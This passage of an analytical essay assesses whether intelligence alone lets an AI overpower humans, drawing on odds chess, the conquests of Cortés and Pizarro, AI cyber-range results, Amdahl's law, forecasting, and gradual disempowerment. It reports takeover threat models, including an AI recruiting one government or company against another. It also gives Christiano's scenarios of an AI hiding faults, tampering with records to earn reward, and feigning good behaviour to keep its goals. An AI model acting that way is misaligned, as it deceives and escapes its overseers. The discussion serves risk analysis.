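An AI running in thousands of copies would be more like a whole country, such as Britain, than a single inventor, such as Trevithick. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by the normal means of capitalism, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

A lead in resources can also shrink over time. Grace imagines David, who has more control at the start, and Charlotte, who is more intelligent, and says she knows of no theoretical reason why Charlotte should overtake him. Whether she does depends on how much faster her intelligence lets her resources grow. Suppose David starts with 90 percent of all resources and his resources grow by 5 percent a year. If Charlotte's grow by 10 percent a year, she catches up after about 47 years. If hers double every year, she catches up in less than three and a half.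 The calculation leaves out the possibility that David notices and uses his larger resources to stop her.

### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, a far more skilled player can face an opponent with far more material. Players conventionally value a pawn at 1 point, a knight at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, and each side starts with 39 points besides the king. A stronger player can offer "odds" by starting without some of these pieces.

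An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, used chess handicaps to argue that superhuman intelligence cannot overcome a large material disadvantage. It estimated that the chess program AlphaZero is rated about 3,500 and that each pawn is worth about 200 rating points. On those figures, AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably beat it. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 1,000-point lead is expected to score 99.7 percent.

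Programmers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play at odds. The table gives some of the results. Each player has about a minute for a whole game of bullet, a few minutes for blitz, and an hour or more for classical chess.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
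| Knight | Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster | Classical | Benjamin won two games to one, with five draws |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen, with the opponent giving up a knight | International masters and a grandmaster | Blitz | Leela scored over 86 percent in about 300 games |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | Drawn match |

Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes Nakamura's matches and his surprise at losing with an extra rook. The queen-for-knight result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026). According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the programs had by then played over a million games and were clearly beating grandmasters at rook odds, even in rapid chess, which is slower than blitz. In blitz, a human needed to be nearly as strong as an international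 master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against Leela when it played without its queen.

The essay's prediction therefore failed badly for fast games, partly because extra material is worth less to a player who cannot make full use of it. Nakamura's results roughly illustrate this. Leela's 14–2 score corresponds to a lead of about 340 rating points, and its 9.5–4.5 score to a lead of about 130. An extra two pawns of handicap thus gained Nakamura about 210 points, or roughly 100 per pawn instead of 200. However, the matches were short, and Leela had better hardware in the second.

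Training also mattered. An ordinary chess program chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so when it starts without a queen, it rates its losing moves almost equally. The versions of Leela trained to play at odds are much better at choosing positions in which a human is likely to make a mistake.

People do better when they have more time. Benjamin, who faced an earlier and weaker version of Leela, won his match at classical speed. The Leela team estimates the usual gap between classical and blitz performance at about 500 rating points and thinks odds play widens it. A side with more resources but less skill should therefore try to slow a conflict down.

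*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends playing against the chess engine Leela to people who assume that structural advantages usually beat intelligence in a conflict. The games show that a large material advantage is not always safe against a smarter opponent. But skill has limits, since a player with only a king cannot win under the rules of chess.

Chess may also be a poor model of conflict outside games. Lee points out that both players see the whole board, the rules are far simpler than those of the physical world, and the two sides normally start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Odds chess removes the equal start, but the rules stay fixed and nothing is hidden. A human player also can't call in allies or refuse to play.

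Lee adds that a person playing against a chess program can avoid humiliation by running a copy of it and following its advice, which gives about an even chance in a normal game. With an extra queen, the person would almost certainly win. He therefore thinks the relevant comparison is between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. He expects that rival developers will catch up with a new system within months, and that engineers will still be able to give different goals to copies of the same system. If either expectation is wrong, people could face a much more capable opponent without an adviser they can rely on.

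### The conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The European conquerors of the early sixteenth century are the most often cited case of a small force defeating a vastly larger one. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, uses them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) to argue that a small group can sometimes conquer large regions quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place and is divided. He thinks the group needs better technology and more cunning in strategy and diplomacy, but not enormously more. He concludes that an AI could also take over from a weak starting position.

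The European conquerors had few men, but they had weapons, ships and experience that their opponents lacked. They were not innately more intelligent, but greater intelligence might give an AI similar advantages.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, when the Aztec Empire ruled several million people. He entered the empire's capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. In 1520 the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Cortés returned the next year and took the city after a siege of almost three months.

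In 1532 Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru with 168 men, while Atahualpa's army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. In the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa in 1510 and took the rich port of Malacca in 1511 with little more than a thousand men.

Disease explains part of the American conquests. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor and a large share of the population. It killed many of Cortés's local allies too, but few Spaniards, most of whom had caught it as children. In Peru, Atahualpa's father died some years before Pizarro arrived, and his death set off a civil war between his sons. He may have died in an epidemic, though historians dispute the cause. Disease cannot explain Afonso's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same infections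 as Europeans.

Local allies were at least as important. Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers, perhaps as many as 200,000. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. In Peru, Pizarro gained the support of groups that resented Inca rule or had been on the losing side of the civil war. Local people also helped Afonso at Goa.

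The historian Matthew Restall argues against the story that a few exceptional men won the conquest in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). Much of the evidence for that story comes from reports the conquerors wrote to win rewards from the Spanish crown, so they had a reason to play down their allies. From the Tlaxcalans' side, the fall of Tenochtitlan looks like a local war in which they made use of the Spaniards. Restall also stresses that the conquest took much longer than it does in the story. An independent Inca state survived until 1572, and the last Maya kingdom until 1697.

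Other historians give technology a larger role. Camilla Townsend argues that steel weapons, horses and ships gave the Spaniards an advantage and that the Aztecs quickly recognised it. Ships also let the Spaniards bring in more men and supplies, so Cortés did not have to win with only the 500 soldiers he started with.

The clearest evidence for cunning is Cortés's victory over another Spaniard, Pánfilo de Narváez. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Narváez to arrest Cortés, with a force about three times the size of the one Cortés led against him. Cortés bribed some of Narváez's officers with gold, attacked at night and captured him. Most of the defeated men then joined Cortés. Both sides had the same weapons and immunity to disease, so Cortés won mainly through planning and persuasion, although the gold helped.

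A list of famous conquests leaves out the failures. Juan Ponce de León died of a wound after trying to settle Florida in 1521. Narváez led about 300 men there in 1528, and four survived. Even Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. Europeans did not reliably win with their weapons and experience, and their success depended a good deal on finding enemies who were already divided.

Kokotajlo's cases are still evidence against a common argument that AI takeover is unlikely because an AI would begin with almost no resources of its own. The conquerors got most of their soldiers from the societies they were invading. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join Cortés and kept privileges under Spanish rule, but they ended up as subjects of an empire far stronger than the one they had helped to destroy. An AI could similarly offer one government or company help against another, and each might accept even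 though together they could have stopped it.

### AI against a hardened computer network

AI systems can now overcome some defences that people have built against intruders. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The designers had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

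The conditions favoured the models. Nobody was actively defending the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute ran them with their safeguards off. The result supports a limited version of SUFFICIENCY, in which an intelligent agent with some access can obtain much more. It is weaker evidence for DECISIVENESS, because a real company's staff and AI systems could respond during an attack.

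However, the models' abilities had grown quickly. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, did so. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the harder one.

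## Long plans and slow experiments

An AI system attacking a computer network sees the result of each attempt almost at once, so it can fail and try again thousands of times a day. Most other results take longer. A doctor may wait a year to learn whether a new drug helps a patient, and a company may need ten years to learn whether its strategy was right. Greater intelligence may add little in such cases, because everybody has to wait for the same results or because nobody can predict that far ahead.

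### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use the term "marginal return" for what one more unit of something adds while everything else stays the same. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, applies the idea to thinking. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a project that is short of something else gains little from more intelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists five limits of this kind:

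- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments.
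- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He thinks only the last of these is permanent. Over time, intelligence makes it possible to get around the others, for instance by designing a bigger particle accelerator or replacing an animal experiment with a test on cells.

A simple formula shows how tightly waiting can limit a project. Suppose it takes H years of thinking and W years of waiting, and an AI thinks s times as fast as people do. The project then runs faster by a factor of

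(H + W)/(H/s + W)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, the factor can never exceed 1 + H/W.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20 percent | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but a better researcher may need fewer experiments or invent quicker ones. Amodei's forecast for biology depends on this. He imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses they would make major discoveries at least ten times as quickly, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that they could fit a century into one year, because some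 experiments have to follow others and not all of them can succeed the first time.

His evidence for high returns is that a few researchers, often the same people repeatedly, make most of the important discoveries, and that many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

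This evidence is weaker than it looks. Successful researchers also attract the most money and the best students, so their repeated success does not show how much skill contributed. Biologists spent much of the delay with CRISPR finding out what it did, and they did not confirm by experiment until 2007 that it protects bacteria against viruses. A cleverer scientist might have guessed this sooner but would still have had to run the experiment.

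In 2026 Amodei repeated his forecast of the tenfold speed-up and expected early signs of progress within months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. But in July 2026 he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports. He blamed limits in current systems, in researchers' ability to use them and in the infrastructure around science.

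Chollet, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, makes the more radical claim that intelligence itself has an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, because at some point the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He accepts that individual humans have not reached that point. Unlimited data and instant experiments would remove most of the limits Amodei describes, but not Chollet's.

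### Planning further ahead

Barak and Edelman use the Swedish test scores to support a larger argument about time. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, but they doubt that an AI with long-term goals of its own would defeat people who use AI for short-term tasks. They call a task short-term if someone can judge the finished product on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A plan to maximise a company's value over the next decade is long-term.

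Their main reason is that uncertainty grows as a planner looks further ahead, until even the best method does no better than a rule of thumb. Suppose that two planners start with perfect foresight, and that one's foresight halves for every year it looks ahead while the more intelligent one's halves for every two years.

| Time ahead | Less intelligent planner | More intelligent planner | Difference |
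|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 94 percent | 97 percent | 3 points |
| 2 years | 25 percent | 50 percent | 25 points |
| 10 years | 0.1 percent | 3 percent | 3 points |

The more intelligent planner has the greatest advantage when planning two years ahead. Both planners can predict nearly everything a few weeks ahead and little ten years ahead. This is why Barak and Edelman think AI is better suited to engineering than to ruling. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human executive with AI engineers and advisers, and see no strong reason to expect the first to win.

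They add that long-term planning is hard to train. If an AI receives a reward only at the end of a series of actions, and each action has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, it reaches the reward 37 percent of the time when the series has 100 actions, but only about once in 23,000 attempts when it has 1,000. A chess program can start again after each of millions of games, but nobody can restart a company or a country after a failed attempt.

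Chess also provides evidence against them, as they acknowledge in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. Such contests have largely disappeared since the programs improved, presumably because the human no longer contributes anything. If the same happened in business, the firm with the human executive would be at a disadvantage.

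The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the comparison with chaotic systems such as the weather. Weather stays within fixed bounds, so a distant forecast settles into the long-run average for the season. Wealth and technology have kept growing instead of settling into an average, so a better planner could gain a lasting lead. Barak answered that growth is the predictable part, that a simple rule captures it well enough, and that the rest is mostly noise, which harms complicated forecasts more than simple ones.

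Barak may be right about forecasting total growth, but that does not determine who benefits. Someone whose wealth grows a little faster than everyone else's each year, like Charlotte in Grace's example, eventually takes the lead without planning more than a year ahead. This helps an AI only if it keeps its small advantage every year, but Barak and Edelman expect people to have equally good short-term tools. Kosoy doubts that as well, because people have to tell a tool exactly what they want. In a conflict between computer networks, for example, it is hard to specify everything that counts as an intrusion.

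Another participant objected more simply that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning would rely on short-range plans instead, such as breaking into computers. The UK AI Security Institute's results make that possibility more serious than it was in 2022.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that an AI could be dangerous even if it were no better than people at planning far ahead. He described two ways this could happen. In the first, a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it when the results look good. The AI finds that it can also earn the reward by hiding faults and tampering with the records. The company later discovers some of this and trains the AI not to do it. An AI that wants to avoid ever being caught, even after the current task ends, would also pass that training, so the company could accidentally give the AI long-term goals. Christiano's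 wild guess was a 40 percent chance of a significant problem of this kind if training methods stayed roughly the same.

In the second, an AI acquires a long-term goal by accident during training and behaves well so that its developers will not change it. He estimated about a 25 percent chance that this would become a serious problem fairly soon and that simple fixes would not solve it.

Edelman replied that deception would have to be extremely consistent to refute the essay, because people could otherwise use the honest systems. He also expected companies to act once a misbehaving AI cost them money. Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be much better, but pointed out that people may be unable to tell which systems are honest. His argument bypasses the horizon argument, because planning skill matters less if people would not detect an AI's aims.

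### How far ahead people and AI can forecast

Forecasting contests offer a partial test of whether skill helps less when people predict further ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Skill can therefore still matter over decades, but only on some questions. The two groups differed more in knowledge than in intelligence, though, so the result supports Barak and Edelman only indirectly.

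The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, which compares AI models with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been exceptionally accurate. The test uses the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each stated probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025, after an adjustment for difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. Based on the rate of improvement up to then, the institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028.

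Some ForecastBench questions concern events ten years away. The test began in 2024, so nobody can score those forecasts yet. If two forecasters scored equally on questions about the next few months, we still would not know which one plans better over a decade. The shortage of results also makes it hard to train an AI on ten-year questions.

### Designing organisms by thought

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to overcome many of these delays, at least in biology. Understanding AI quotes their guess that it "wouldn't take a week" for such a system to master DNA well enough to design new forms of life. They describe trees as factories that copy themselves and turn air into wood, and they think the hard part of building such things is understanding DNA rather than making the tools.

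Lee finds an inconsistency in their book. In the early chapters, they argue that engineers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so cannot predict what they will get. They compare this to evolution, which produced the peacock's tail and would produce something quite different if it ran again. Lee accepts the point and applies it to all living things, which also grew without a designer. He thinks some systems are so complex that no amount of intelligence could fully understand them, so even the best designer has to run experiments, which are slow and often fail.

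The inconsistency is smaller than Lee suggests. People can study a living peacock and sequence its genes, even though nobody could have predicted its tail from its distant ancestors. Engineers also don't need to understand an organism completely to use it. In 1978 they got bacteria to produce human insulin when most of what happens in a bacterium was still unknown.

Attempts to design whole genomes support Lee more clearly. In the 2010s, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute tried to build a bacterium with as few genes as possible. Their first design, which relied largely on existing knowledge, did not produce a living cell. They succeeded in 2016 after testing which genes the cell could do without, but they still did not know what 149 of the finished cell's 473 genes did.

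In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for a tiny virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Few people had expected an AI to write a working genome so soon, but most of the designs failed, and the researchers could find out which only by testing them in the laboratory. A tree's genome is tens of thousands of times as long. These results are evidence against a one-week timetable for today's systems. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might get far more designs right the first time.

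### Mathematics, medicine and AI research

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, so their field shows what AI can do when thought is nearly the only input. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October and the next day put it into a form that a computer could check. The same month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

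These proofs show that it was possible to do much better than the best human mathematicians. Fast checking also helped produce them, since an AI can discard a faulty proof within minutes and try again.

Medicine has no such shortcut. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI identified the protein that the drug targets, and generative AI designed the molecule. In an earlier trial, after 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air. The final trial is expected to enrol 320 patients.

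Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient received the drug in September 2026. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if things go well. Insilico has said that it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to choosing the molecule. Even if AI had done that part instantly, patients would still have to wait most of a decade for the rest.

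AI research falls between the two. Researchers have to train and test models, but these experiments run on computers and many can run at once. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (with a range of 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up and attributed most of it to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put AI's share at roughly 80 percent.

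Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. But even if they were accurate, Amdahl's law could explain why the company was not moving 12 times as fast. If some tasks become 12 times as fast but the rest, which originally took 45 percent of the time, do not speed up, the overall pace only doubles. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit, though some of his colleagues disagree with his model.

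METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report, including METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how close any limit is.

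The effect on the wider economy is much smaller so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), says that the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes and that most firms use AI little or not at all.

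AI's small effect so far is weak evidence of how large the effect could become, because few firms use it intensively. Factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around them. The small effect does show, however, that an AI able to prove famous conjectures does not automatically transform the economy.

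### Whether the delays can shrink

Drug trials take so long partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than the old ones. Let d be a drug's average benefit, measured in standard deviations of patients' outcomes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit, researchers need about 16/d² patients in each group, which is 1,600 if d is 0.1 but only 64 if d is 0.5. Amodei also argues that more effective drugs can be tested faster. He notes that regulators approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines in nine months and thinks two would arguably have been enough.

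A better drug does not make side effects appear sooner. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular reaction, researchers can be about 95 percent sure that it affects fewer than one in 1,000 people. A reaction that takes five years to develop will not show up in a one-year trial of any size.

Parallel work saves time but takes more money and volunteers. Compounds entering human trials usually have a one-in-ten chance of approval, so a company testing them one after another would need ten attempts on average to get one approved. If it tested 22 at once, and their chances were independent, it would have a 90 percent chance of at least one approval in the time one attempt takes. If an AI raised each compound's chance to one in two, the company would need to test only four at once for slightly better odds. Parallel work doesn't help where each experiment depends on the result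 of the last.

Simulation can replace an experiment once enough real experiments have shown what to simulate. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes, where laboratory work could take months or years. It learned from about 170,000 shapes that researchers had measured over half a century. Nobody has comparable data on how a whole human body responds to a new drug. An AI could help collect it, but that would still take years. The delays can therefore shrink, but the first large reduction may be slow to arrive.

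Legal delays are different because they slow an AI only if it respects the law or people can enforce it. Amodei's forecast assumes that the AI accepts these constraints. An AI that meant to harm people would have no reason to run a safety trial, but it would still need to find out whether its methods worked.

Slow experiments could give people time to notice such an AI and stop it, but governments are slow too. Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to his country of geniuses.

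## Markets, institutions and other processes that no one directs

Congress is slow partly because no member can pass a law alone. Hundreds of members bargain over a bill, and they may vote on a text that none of them would have written. Markets also produce results that no participant chose, but they involve far more people and have no final vote. If such processes settle the most important outcomes, the most intelligent party, like everyone else, may have less control than the dominance argument implies.

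### How competition can trap every firm

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that are deciding whether to replace their workers with AI. Replacing workers saves wages. But workers are also customers, so when they lose their income, every firm in the sector sells less. If all jobs are equally easy to automate, a firm's profit per job changes by

sα − ℓᾱ

Here α is the share of its workers that the firm replaces, and ᾱ is the average share across all firms. For each worker it replaces, the firm saves s and the sector loses ℓ in spending. The table shows how one firm's profit changes when there are two firms, s = 3 and ℓ = 4.

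| | The other firm keeps its workers | The other firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its workers | 0 | −2 |
| This firm automates | +1 | −1 |

Each firm is better off by 1 if it automates, whatever the other does, so both automate and end up with lower profits than if neither had. The firms in the model foresee this, so more intelligent managers would make the same choice. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

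A monopolist would keep its workers, because automating a job would save 3 in wages but lose 4 in sales. The incentive to automate is stronger with ten firms than with two, because each firm bears only a tenth of the lost sales it causes. With two firms, a tax of 2 per automated job would solve the problem by charging each firm for the sales its rival loses.

The trap depends on how much automation saves relative to the lost spending. If it saved 5 per worker instead of 3, both firms would gain from it. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, the saving is twice the lost spending, and each further job is harder to automate than the last. Some automation is then best for the firms jointly, but in a highly competitive market they automate twice that much. The model does not show how many real firms are in this position. Laid-off workers who quickly find other jobs keep spending, which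 makes ℓ smaller.

### Prices and dispersed knowledge

Undirected processes can also work better than a plan. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that markets use knowledge no planner could collect. Running an economy would be a problem of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant facts, but they are spread among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. A central planner would have to rely on statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality.

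Hayek uses tin as an example. Suppose a mine closes and the price of tin rises from $30 to $40 a kilogram. A food company that can use other packaging for the equivalent of $35 switches. A solder manufacturer whose best substitute would cost $100 keeps buying tin. The remaining tin goes to the firms that would find tin hardest to replace, although neither buyer needs to know that a mine has closed.

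Competition helps in the tin market because the price makes each buyer pay for using something that others want. But it does damage when firms automate, because no firm has to pay for the sales its rivals lose as a result.

Hayek's argument applies to a superintelligence too, because the planner's problem is missing information rather than poor reasoning. He allowed that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same solution as the market. Computers and sensors have made detailed information much easier to collect than it was in 1945. But some information may not exist until people have to choose. For example, a manufacturer may not know what it would pay for tin until the price goes up.

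An AI could become powerful within an economy without planning it. Like anyone else, it could trade at market prices without knowing why tin had become scarce. Hayek therefore gives a reason to doubt SUFFICIENCY when the goal is to direct a whole economy in detail, but little reason to doubt that an intelligent trader could get rich.

### How much individual leaders matter

Tolstoy thought that famous leaders had almost no influence on history, while the historian Thomas Carlyle thought that a few great men largely determined it. The question is hard to test because how a country is doing often affects when it changes leaders. Voters, for example, are more likely to remove a president during a recession.

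Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy. They found 57 suitable cases between 1945 and 2000. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

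A new leader may be better or worse than the old one, so they looked at the size of the changes rather than their direction. (The average change was almost exactly zero.) Growth also fluctuates when the leader stays the same. Let J be the variance of the changes in growth, divided by the variance one would expect if leaders made no difference. Then

J = 1 + Tθ²/σ²

where T is the five years on each side, σ is the normal yearly fluctuation in growth and θ is the effect of one standard deviation of leader quality. Jones and Olken found that J was 1.31 and σ about 6 percentage points, which makes θ about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 16 percent larger. When they pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes, which supports the method.

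The effect in autocracies was 2.1 percentage points a year, and it was especially clear where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. China's economy, for example, grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year after his death. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies.

Democratic leaders may still influence growth. The method cannot detect an effect if successors closely resemble the leaders they replace, and when a prime minister dies, the next one often comes from the same party. Identifying which leaders made the difference is also hard. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant.

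"Quality" in this research means whatever makes growth faster or slower, so the results don't measure the effect of intelligence. But they suggest that one person's influence depends heavily on the limits on that person's office. An AI that took over the powers of an unrestrained ruler could change a country a great deal, even if it was no more intelligent than the rulers in the study.

### Losing influence without a takeover

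*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) calls a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" if it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. People at the front and back can swap places without changing where the group ends up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one member to leave the group.

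Critch's main AI example is a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another until they no longer need people. They supply cheap goods for years, so regulators find it hard to show that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up the farmland and water that humans need. The ending is the same in two variants, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers and one in which banks automate instead of being left behind. Critch concludes that correcting one company's AI would not be enough and that someone would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

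One reader replied that Critch's story assumes firms always adopt the most efficient method, even though large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object. Another thought the biggest dangers come from agents with harmful aims. It is also unclear why companies whose AI really served their shareholders would destroy the shareholders' drinking water. In the story, training produced the companies' real objectives, which are opaque, and nobody has checked that they match what people want. So part of the danger comes from the aims of AI systems, and competition explains why people keep giving those systems more authority.

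Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to seize power. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. About 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work, most people would have less money to spend and could no longer apply pressure by striking. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

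They also argue that people might notice this and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which would weaken the laws meant to restrain them.

In an August 2025 interview, the podcaster Rob Wiblin raised a different objection with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Wiblin said that if people own the AI systems, they will get the profits and be richer than ever. Duvenaud compared such owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is better evidence that owners would lose influence than that they would lose their livelihoods, since many aristocratic families stayed rich by ordinary standards. Duvenaud concedes that humans might keep a small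 share of the profits forever.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could cause enough unrest to interrupt that progress. Duvenaud doesn't expect the gradual process to run its full course either. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people first lose some influence and then lose control to AI more abruptly.

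### Whether anyone can steer technology

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, go further in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the water but cannot stop it from reaching the bottom.

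Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the method still used to produce the world's aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.

Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas could replace it. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else is as powerful and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They admit that worldwide restraint on human cloning looks like a real exception, but think it shows little because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

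In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago answers that societies often leave useful inventions unused. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Governments also subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and the United States reached the Moon long before any market would have paid for the trip. Drago adds that the theory is unfalsifiable if its defenders can always say that a technology nobody built must not have offered a decisive advantage. He also asks why a company would need to recruit engineers to build something inevitable. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Drago himself co-founded an AI company, and he argues for tools that assist workers instead of replacing them.

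Simultaneous discoveries show that the world did not need Bell to get the telephone, but they don't rule out that governments acting together could have delayed or redirected it. Nuclear weapons are also weaker evidence than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Only nine countries have them, far fewer than could build them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Even if full automation is inevitable in the long run, a delay of a few decades could give people time to make it safer.

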